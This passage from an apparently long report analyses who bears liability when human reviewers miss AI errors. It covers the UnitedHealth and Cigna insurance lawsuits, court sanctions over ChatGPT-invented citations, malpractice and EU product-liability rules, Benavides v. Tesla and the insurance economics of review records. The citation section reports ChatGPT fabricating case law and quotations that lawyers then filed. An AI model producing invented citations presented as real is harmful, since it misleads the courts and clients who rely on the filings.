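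UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused. From their own case files alone, the plaintiffs would probably have learned which doctor signed each denial, but little about how the company expected its doctors to use the tool.

On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on what else the company had to disclose. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), covers much of the evidence that an outsider would need to judge the review:

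- **Oversight.** UnitedHealth must produce its internal AI Review Board's documents on the review and oversight of nH Predict, and name the board's members. The company had argued that these were irrelevant to a contract claim.
- **Incentives.** It must produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital, going back to November 2017. Elkins refused to order the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.
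- **Training.** It must identify everyone responsible for training medical directors and care coordinators to use nH Predict. It must also produce its policies and training documents on claims for skilled nursing facilities.
- **Reviewers.** It must give the names and contact details of the staff who took part in decisions to end cover for 300 patients in the proposed class. The company had said that naming everyone involved would mean thousands of people.
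- **Purpose.** It must disclose what the tool was for, including whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth.

Elkins did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. That limit is reasonable for a claim about who made the decisions. The code might show how nH Predict calculated that a patient needed 17 days of care, but not whether a doctor felt free to approve 25 days.

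Evidence about incentives could answer that question. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If the documents confirm such a target, a doctor who read a patient's whole file could still have had little freedom to disagree with the tool. If they show that doctors often departed from the prediction without penalty, they would support UnitedHealth's account.

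The 300 patients could also serve as an audit sample. If the parties chose them at random, they could estimate the share of cases in which a doctor made an independent decision to within about six percentage points, provided they could establish what happened in each case. The order sets no method for choosing the patients. Staff may also remember little about decisions they made years ago, leaving the plaintiffs to depend on whatever the system recorded.

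The plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so even if these figures are accurate, they do not mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong. According to a 2024 Senate report cited in Elkins's order, UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but the rate could also have risen if the company had told its doctors to apply stricter criteria.

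By 10 August 2026, lawyers had not yet questioned any witnesses about the facts, and neither side had argued whether the case could proceed as a class action, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The company was asking to add a defence against a new theory of damages.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal documents about PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna. PxDx flags claims for tests and treatments that Cigna does not accept for the diagnosis on the claim, and a Cigna doctor then signs off on the refusal. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

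The time spent on each claim may have varied widely around the average. The doctors might have spent five minutes on each of 1,000 difficult claims, about 83 hours in total, and signed the other 299,000 in large batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 refusals at once took about ten seconds. However the doctors divided their time, 100 hours is far too little for them to have read the medical records behind most of these claims.

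Cigna says they did not need to. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool, not AI, that checks whether doctors have submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures. It says the check takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and helps pay doctors faster. It also called the reporting biased and incomplete. A patient may still have to pay the bill, but Cigna's argument makes the short review time less damning. If a refusal depends only on whether two codes match, there may be nothing in the patient's history for a doctor to weigh.

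The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in California, relied on health plans under which a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed parts of the case but let the central claims proceed. In his view, letting an algorithm decide while a doctor signed off on its results in batches would conflict with the plain language of the plans.

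That was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a US court generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or failed to review any particular one. The plaintiffs still have to prove what happened and that it affected their own claims.

By 24 August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by lawyers for the two sides. Lawyers had also questioned several Cigna witnesses, including one who spoke for the company. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026 and that written arguments on that issue continue until March 2027. A similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, draws on the same documents and witnesses.

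Both insurers face the same difficulty because their own documents named a doctor as the person who decides. The plaintiffs pointed to those documents rather than to a rule that every refusal needs a minimum number of minutes. They would have had less to sue over if the companies had told customers that software would apply fixed rules, with a doctor available on appeal, although state laws such as California's SB 1120 now limit how far a health insurer can rely on software this way.

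### Citations that nobody looked up

A court usually needs discovery to find out whether a doctor read a file, but anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case cited in a filing exists, and if it does not, nobody can have read it. Lawyers also cannot easily say the checking was someone else's job, because by signing a filing in a US federal court they certify that they have made reasonable inquiries into the law behind it.

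In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since become harsher. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written a draft, improved it with ChatGPT and checked the result for errors with other AI tools, but had not reread it before filing.

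The opposing lawyer had not noticed the fabrications either, and the judges found them themselves. The court refused to award that side its legal costs partly because its lawyer had missed them. Two opposing law firms are a better safeguard than two colleagues at the same company, since a firm gains from finding its opponent's mistakes, but that safeguard failed in this case.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an employer's records helped it avoid sanctions. Lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm defending Alabama prison officials, filed motions with citations that one of them had taken from ChatGPT without checking. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One of the three had not used ChatGPT but had signed the filings without checking a colleague's additions. Manasco did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers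 about the risks of AI and required approval for its use. After the problem came to light, the firm also paid for an outside review of its citations in other cases.

An invented citation is strong evidence that no one reviewed the output, but it is not proof. If the Florida lawyer in Hopkins's example corrected his draft and then filed the wrong version, he did carry out a review, but his corrections were not in the document he filed.

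Fake citations are stronger evidence that nobody checked a brief than real citations are that somebody did. A brief in which every case exists may still misstate what those cases decided, and a judge would have to read them to find out. Most AI outputs in medicine, lending or benefits are even harder to check from the outside. A refusal letter can be wrong about a patient's needs without containing any statement that an outsider could look up and disprove. McMahon compared the government's excuse to that of lawyers who blame ChatGPT for false citations, but she needed thousands of documents to reach a conclusion that the judges in the citation cases could draw from the brief.

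### What persuaded the courts

These courts looked for concrete signs that someone had used their own judgement, and none relied on a measured catch rate. McMahon asked for an example of disagreement, and the Amsterdam court asked about the reviewers' qualifications and whether they had heard from the drivers. These questions suit a court because a witness can answer them and a lawyer can test the answers.

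They are good at exposing a review that was entirely nominal, because a reviewer who approved everything, never opened the underlying files and had no relevant knowledge will fail on every point. But they could let a poor review pass. If Fox had spared five grants after reading ChatGPT's reasons, the government could have offered five examples of disagreement, even though he had let hundreds of obvious mistakes through. His catch rate, the share of ChatGPT's mistakes that he caught, would have revealed this. To measure it, an NEH expert could have marked a random sample of 100 of ChatGPT's answers in a day or two.

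Courts also paid more attention to real power than to job titles. McDonald headed the agency and his was the only name on the letters, but his email conceding that DOGE would decide counted for more. The request for UnitedHealth's pay and discipline records rests on the same idea, because those records may show what happened to medical directors who disagreed with nH Predict, whereas a licence shows only that they were qualified to disagree.

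The outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Uber lost because it could not support its account of the review. The patients suing UnitedHealth and Cigna, by contrast, must prove that the companies broke their contracts or the terms of their plans. An American patient might therefore lose on the same thin records that would let Uber's drivers win, so access to the company's records is far more important for the patient.

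### Why records can help either side

A detailed record of review can help the deployer show that it was careful, or help the other party show that it was not.

| Record | What a claimant may find in it | What a deployer may find in it |
|---|---|---|
| Review times | Too little time to read the file | Enough time for the task, and manageable caseloads |
| Overrides and reasons | No disagreement despite obvious errors | Specific outputs that reviewers rejected, and why |
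| Prompts and outputs | Vague instructions and absurd answers that nobody corrected | Clear instructions, with corrections made before use |
| Targets, pay and discipline | Pressure to agree with the AI | Reviewers who disagreed without being penalised |
| Training and qualifications | Staff who did not understand the tool or the subject | Proof of the competence that Uber failed to show |

Some deployers may conclude that it is safer to record less. Sidley advises companies to assume that their prompts and AI outputs could end up as evidence, even if they are inaccurate or no one acted on them. A cautious lawyer might respond by shortening how long the company keeps them. That is often lawful if no law requires the company to keep the records and no lawsuit is expected.

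Keeping no records is also risky, because it leaves a company with little evidence beyond its staff's memory, and a doctor who reviewed thousands of claims is unlikely to remember one from three years ago. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, US federal rules require it to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, or even decide the case against the company.

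## Who pays when a reviewer misses an AI error?

Several parties may owe compensation for the same missed error. An organisation or its insurer usually pays, rather than the reviewer, though the reviewer may still take much of the blame. The developer has to pay if its system was defective, and an EU directive makes a defect easier to prove for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

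Suppose a hospital runs an AI tool on head CT scans and sends the scans and results to an outside reading company. The tool reports no bleeding in one patient's scan, and a radiologist on the company's staff agrees. The hospital then gives the patient a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke. The patient does have a bleed, and the drug makes it worse, causing brain damage and $1 million in losses. The radiologist is the reviewer, the reading company is the employer, the hospital is the deployer and the tool's maker is the developer.

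### The reviewer

To recover damages from the radiologist, the patient must show that the reading fell below the professional standard of care. Courts phrase the standard in different ways, but it is roughly what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. It does not require perfection, and competent radiologists miss some faint bleeds. Other experts usually re-examine the scan and tell the court whether the radiologist should have seen the bleed.

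The review record matters most when those experts disagree. If the bleed was obvious, a log showing 15 minutes of study will not excuse the radiologist for missing it. If it was hard to see, a log showing that the radiologist opened every image and compared an earlier scan supports the claim that the mistake was reasonable. Approval after four seconds suggests that the radiologist exercised no judgement.

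A patient who proves that nobody reviewed the scan may still lose, because the patient must also show that this failure caused the harm. Suppose the radiologist approved the AI's result without opening the scan, but competent radiologists would catch only 40% of bleeds like this one. If the court applies the usual test strictly, the patient gets nothing, because the bleed would probably have been missed anyway. If competent radiologists would catch 60%, the patient gets the full $1 million in damages. Many US states would instead award damages for the lost chance of a better outcome, perhaps $400,000 at a 40% catch rate. English courts have generally refused to do this in medical negligence cases.

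Low catch rates can therefore help a defendant who skipped the review. But an average catch rate means little if an expert can point to a clear bleed on the scan in question. The argument is also awkward for a hospital that has told patients and regulators that human review keeps patients safe.

### How mock jurors judge agreement and disagreement

Most malpractice claims settle privately or take years to reach trial, so researchers have asked people to judge invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some read nothing about AI. Others learned what an AI tool had found, and some of them also learned its error rate. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

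| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and a stated share of its "no bleed" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

Participants judged a radiologist who missed the AI's error no more harshly than one who had worked without AI, and considerably less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong. They were harshest on a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI finding. Radiologists who are unsure therefore have a legal reason to agree with the AI when it reports a problem. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that patients face additional tests and anxiety as a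 result.

The same team found that a change in workflow can reduce this penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who wrongly dismissed an AI's warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

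The experiment does not separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an independent view first. Participants also accepted as fact that the first reading took place, but a real defendant would have to prove it, for instance with an answer that the software locked before showing the AI's. The legal benefit of answering first may exceed the medical one, since Everett and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy when physicians answered before seeing the AI's analysis.

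In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented the same case to 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the views of lay jurors matter less there. In the case, a cancer patient is harmed after her doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice on the chemotherapy dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

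When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. The German physicians' averages were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice earned similar ratings in all three groups. Even the lowest US average was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so rejecting standard advice weakened the doctor's defence but did not eliminate it. The physicians worked at academic hospitals and may differ from court-appointed experts.

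These experiments varied the AI's advice, the doctor's response, the order of the readings and what participants knew about the AI's errors. They did not test how jurors would react to a log showing a four-second review.

### The employer and the deployer

Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong (vicarious liability). In the example, the patient would normally claim against the reading company, and its insurer would pay. Because this liability depends on the radiologist's negligence, this part of the claim against the company fails if the record clears the radiologist.

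The company may also have been careless. If it allowed 30 seconds per scan, the radiologist may have done everything possible in that time, and the claim is then based on the company's staffing decision. Evidence that a review was only nominal can therefore shift the fault from the reviewer to the employer. The patient may not need to prove which scans the radiologist studied if the company's caseloads show that nobody could have studied them properly.

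The hospital is not automatically liable for an outside contractor's mistakes, but US courts often hold a hospital responsible if the patient reasonably believed the radiologist worked there. The hospital may also have been negligent itself, for example by buying the tool without testing it on its own patients or ignoring earlier misses. If it can prove that a competent radiologist reviewed the scan properly, it can reasonably answer the charge that it relied blindly on software. If it promised a review that never took place, it may also face a claim for breaking that promise, like those against UnitedHealth and Cigna.

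When several parties are at fault and one cannot pay, the amount the patient can collect depends on the jurisdiction's liability rules. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the reading company, 50% to the hospital and 20% to the developer, but the reading company is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from either the hospital or the developer. In some US states, each party usually owes only its own share, so the patient would lose $300,000.

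### Contracts that tell customers to check

Developers' terms often require customers to have a person check the AI's output before using it. Such a clause in a hospital's contract with a developer does not by itself defeat a patient's claim against either of them, because the patient never agreed to it.

Proof of review can determine who ultimately bears the loss. If a hospital pays the patient and then asks the AI developer to contribute, the developer can demand proof that someone checked the scan. A hospital that recorded only the reviewer's name and a timestamp may be unable to provide it. A cap on liability can matter even more. If the contract limits the developer's liability to $100,000 in fees, a hospital that has paid $1 million may recover no more than a tenth of it, however good its review record is.

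The hospital can reply that the clause requires something the product was not designed to allow. If the developer advertised that the tool would let one radiologist do the work of four, it is in a weak position to insist that someone should have studied every scan at length. Whether a court accepts this argument depends on the clause's wording and on local rules about unfair terms.

Bauer analyses contracts in which the seller of an AI-assisted service promises to pay a fixed sum if the work fails. A firm that trusts its reviewers can afford to promise more than one that does not, so clients can use the size of the promise to infer something about the quality of review, which they cannot observe. However, the client must still prove the failure. If it can do so only half the time, the promised sum must be $2 million for the client to recover a $1 million loss on average.

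Courts may not enforce a promise to pay that much. English courts reject a sum that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in performance, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining reviewers' skills as such an interest. He considers US law even stricter. When a failure is harder to prove, the promised sum has to be larger, which makes a court less likely to enforce it in full.

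### The developer and the new EU directive

Product liability concerns the product rather than the care taken by the person who used it. In Florida, for example, courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For drugs and medical devices, many US courts let the manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A competent reviewer can therefore protect the developer from some claims, though a warning does not cure a defective design.

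The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It makes manufacturers, including developers of AI systems, strictly liable. A deployer counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product, sells it under its own name or develops its own tool. The directive therefore does not cover the reviewer or the hospital in the example, and the patient would have to sue them under national law.

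Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and mainly for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. The patient with the missed bleed can claim, but someone who wrongly lost a loan or a welfare payment cannot, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It therefore excludes many of the decisions for which organisations promise human review.

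Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* points out that this is hard when the manufacturer knows far more about the product. The directive therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

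A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules whose purpose is to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes whatever the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

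A single missed bleed does not make the tool defective, because the public cannot expect perfect software. But the patient could ask the developer for its test results and past complaints. If these show that the tool misses far more bleeds than the developer claimed, the patient's case becomes much stronger. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices in 2028, a tool that lacks the required human oversight features could also trigger the presumption about safety rules.

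Under the directive, a liable developer owes the patient full compensation even if the radiologist's failure to notice the error contributed to the damage, though the developer may seek a contribution from the radiologist under national law. The developer's contract with the hospital cannot exclude its liability to the patient, and a warning to check every output does not make an otherwise defective product safe. Review records therefore matter more in the dispute between the developer, the hospital and the reading company than in the patient's claim against the developer. However, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also the careless user.

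According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Tools already on the market by then generally stay under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software counted as a product.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned. EU law will therefore make it easier for a patient to prove that the tool was defective, but not that someone reviewed its output carelessly.

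| Payer | Usual basis of liability | If the record shows a careful review | If the record shows a nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Negligence | Can argue that the mistake was reasonable | Can blame only the working conditions |
| Employer | Negligence of its staff, or its own | Shares the reviewer's defence | Pays, and must also defend its staffing |
| Deployer | Its own negligence or broken promises | Can show that it did not rely blindly on the tool | Has a weaker claim for contribution from the developer |
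| Developer | Defective product or breach of contract | Finds it harder to blame the deployer | In the EU, still owes the injured person in full if the tool was defective, but can seek a contribution |

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the blame for a fatal car crash between the driver, who was supervising an automated system, and the system's developer. The system operated continuously, so the case is only a partial guide to those in which a person approves each output.

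George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo in April 2019 with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

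McGee accepted that watching the road was his job. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But Tesla had data showing that he was an unreliable supervisor. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing on Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

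The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main arguments against Tesla were that it had not confined Autopilot to suitable roads or done enough to keep drivers attentive. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

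The total compensation was about $129 million, so McGee's 67% share of the fault came to roughly $86 million. He was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla does not have to cover his share. Under the new EU directive, a bystander in the same position could claim the full compensation from the manufacturer. Marquette University Law School notes that if McGee had sued, his share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most US states.

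Tesla has appealed. Business groups supporting the appeal argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say that location limits, driver-facing cameras and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard at the time, and that such braking can cause accidents by reacting to hazards that aren't there. They also warn that holding a company liable for a reckless user will discourage safety features. One of the groups represents property and casualty insurers.

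The plaintiffs' own experts gave these arguments some support by conceding that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. The brief's complaint about hindsight is less convincing, because Tesla had data on McGee's inattention before the crash. A developer of office software could face a similar argument if its data showed that a customer's staff approved outputs in two seconds, although a jury verdict in a driving case sets no precedent for such a claim.

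Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

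### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it.

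Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, hold lawmakers partly responsible. When lawmakers worry about an algorithm's weaknesses, they often add a person to the process without asking what that person can realistically do. The paper calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The strengths on such lists don't simply add up, because combining people and machines creates new problems.

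Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person might have, including correcting errors, protecting people's dignity and being accountable. They want lawmakers to specify which role the person has and to regulate the person and machine as one system, as existing rules do for railways and nuclear reactors. If an organisation says its reviewers are there to catch errors but gives them only enough time to sign off, it is in practice using them to take the blame.

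Radiologists expect to bear some of the liability. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

The organisation usually pays, because employers are liable for their staff and insurers cover most professional negligence. English law lets an employer recover damages from the careless employee, but after a 1957 case, insurers agreed not to use this right unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The company that made the AI may also have to pay. Tesla owes more than $240 million over a crash involving its Autopilot system, even though the jury considered the driver twice as responsible as Tesla.

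That reply is largely right about money, but a reviewer can also lose a licence, a job or a reputation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charges. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board had identified her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's inadequate oversight of its drivers.

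There is also a good case for holding professionals responsible for what they sign. Patients, courts and colleagues rely on a signature because the signer takes responsibility for the work. If a lawyer could escape blame by saying that ChatGPT had invented a citation, courts would have little reason to rely on the signature on a brief. A professional can also refuse to sign, although this is easier for a partner in a law firm than for a junior employee with a quota.

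Both arguments have merit, and blame should depend on how much control the reviewer had. Blaming a lawyer for a fake citation is fair because citations are easy to check. McGee also had a clear view and enough time to react, so he was not simply a crumple zone, even though Tesla could have done more to restrict him. Blaming a radiologist who had 30 seconds per scan and never saw the earlier images would be much less fair. Records of caseloads and of what the reviewer could see help distinguish these cases, but the employer usually holds those records.

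### The incentive to keep thin records

Detailed records can help either side in court, so whether they save a firm money depends on how many of its reviews are careful. Suppose each claim is worth $1 million. With detailed records, a firm loses 20% of claims if the reviewer was careful and 90% if the reviewer merely clicked to approve. With thin records, the court cannot tell the difference, and the firm loses 50% either way. Detailed records therefore cut the firm's average loss per claim from $500,000 to $200,000 when the review was careful, but raise it to $900,000 when it was not.

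A firm has to choose its record-keeping before it knows which reviews will lead to claims. With these figures, detailed records save money only if the reviewer was careful in more than about 57% of the claims. Even a good firm may find that hard to achieve, because claims arise from missed errors, and careless reviewers miss more of them.

Suppose careful reviews catch 80% of errors and nominal ones catch 10%. If 80% of a firm's reviews are careful, then of every 100 errors, careful reviews miss 16 (80 × 0.2) and nominal ones miss 18 (20 × 0.9). Only 47% of the missed errors come from careful reviews, so the firm would save money by keeping thin records. If 90% of its reviews were careful, that share would rise to 67%, and detailed records would be cheaper.

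The result depends on how courts treat a missing record. If they assumed it would have hurt the firm's case, firms would no longer benefit from keeping thin records. The new EU directive does this only partly, because a court presumes a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence it has, but not when it never recorded any. A firm that does not record how its staff review outputs will also find it harder to improve their work.

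Reviewers may also behave differently if they know a record will be kept. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports a small experiment in which radiologists at one site read 90 chest X-rays. Wrong AI results misled them less when they believed the hospital would delete those results from the patient's file than when they expected it to keep them. One explanation is that a stored AI finding makes disagreement legally riskier. This supports keeping the reviewer's reasons along with the AI's finding, so that later readers can see why they differed. However, the radiologists faced no real legal risk.

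Evidence is also safer if more than one party has a copy. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had never received the full package of crash data from McGee's car. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs' experts recovered the package from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The data had been on Tesla's servers all along, and Tesla called this an honest mistake. The Spokesman-Review reported that Judge Bloom found insufficient evidence that the company had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for related costs.

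The plaintiffs could check Tesla's account only because the car's computer had survived. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to make sure their insurer keeps the wreck after a serious crash until someone has established what happened. A patient has no comparable evidence to keep, because the hospital and its suppliers usually hold every copy of the review record.

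## Why does it matter to an insurer whether review can be observed?

An insurer that cannot observe how well firms review their AI outputs has to charge careful and careless firms similar prices, which gives the careful ones a reason to buy less cover or go elsewhere (adverse selection). Once a firm has cover, it can also cut back on review while the insurer pays for the errors (moral hazard). Evidence about review can reduce both problems, but collecting it costs money, and insurers tend to inspect closely only when a policy is large or the insurer specialises in the risk.

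### Two firms at one price

The two firms in the earlier example each have 10,000 outputs a year. After review, the careful firm leaves 20 errors and the careless one leaves 90. If each remaining error has a 5% chance of leading to a $50,000 claim, expected claims are $50,000 a year for the careful firm (20 × 0.05 × $50,000) and $225,000 for the careless one. An insurer would break even by charging those amounts as premiums, before its costs and profit.

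If the insurer covers equal numbers of careful and careless firms and cannot tell them apart, it has to charge each firm $137,500. Each careful firm overpays by $87,500, and each careless firm underpays by the same amount.

The careful firm would therefore pay up to $87,500 a year for an audit that proved its quality and earned it the lower premium. That figure depends on the other firms in the pool:

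| Share of careful firms | Shared premium | Careful firm's overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $207,500 | $157,500 |
| 50% | $137,500 | $87,500 |
| 90% | $67,500 | $17,500 |

How much an audit can cost and still be worthwhile also depends on who arranges it. An insurer that audits every applicant from a pool split evenly between careful and careless firms pays for two audits for each careful firm it finds, so each audit must cost less than $43,750. If firms have to request and pay for their own audits, careless ones have no reason to apply, and the limit is $87,500.

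A fairly small test could separate these two firms. Suppose an auditor places ten seeded errors in each firm's ordinary queue and passes any firm that catches at least five. The careful firm, which catches 80% of errors, would pass more than 99% of the time, while the careless firm, which catches 10%, would pass less than 0.2% of the time. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% would take many more seeded errors.

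Sorting the firms moves $87,500 from the careless firm to the careful one, and someone has to pay for the audit. It prevents errors and reduces total losses only if the careless firm improves its review, for instance because its premium has risen to $225,000.

### Why careful firms may buy less cover

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyses a market in which customers know their own risk of an accident but insurers do not. It shows that a single contract for everyone cannot last. A rival can draw away the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, which appeals to them more than to high-risk customers. The original insurer then loses money on the customers who remain.

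If this market has an equilibrium, high-risk customers get full cover at a price that reflects their risk. Low-risk customers get a lower rate but only partial cover, because full cover at that rate would attract high-risk customers too.

In the example, suppose the careless firm would pay $35,000 on top of its expected losses to avoid all the uncertainty, and proportionately less to avoid part of it. A policy at the careful firm's rate would save the careless firm $175,000 multiplied by the share of losses covered, but leave it with the uncertainty on the remaining share. The two effects balance when the policy covers one-sixth of losses. If the insurer offered any more cover at that rate, the careless firm would buy the policy too, so the careful firm has to bear five-sixths of its own losses.

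Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that this is pure waste, because the presence of high-risk customers makes low-risk customers worse off without benefiting the high-risk ones. They also found that the market may have no stable set of contracts, for example when high-risk customers are few. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later revised the model to let insurers and customers choose what to disclose. In their version, a stable outcome always exists and includes a contract that both groups buy. Low-risk customers pay the pooled price for it, so they subsidise high-risk customers.

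### When cover makes review less worthwhile

Suppose careful review costs $120,000 a year more than nominal review, or $12 per output. It prevents 70 errors and therefore $175,000 in expected claims, so an uninsured firm should pay for it. But if the firm is fully insured and its premium doesn't depend on its review, it saves $120,000 by switching to nominal review, and the insurer's expected payouts rise by $175,000. As Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) put it, people with complete insurance have no incentive to avoid the accident.

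Real firms also worry about their reputation, their clients and their licences. *Moral Hazard in the Insurance Industry*, a survey of recent evidence, found rather weak evidence that insurance makes people take more risks, but it suggested that insured people do less of the prevention that is costly and hard to keep up. Careful review is both, because a firm pays for it every day and seldom sees the claims it prevented.

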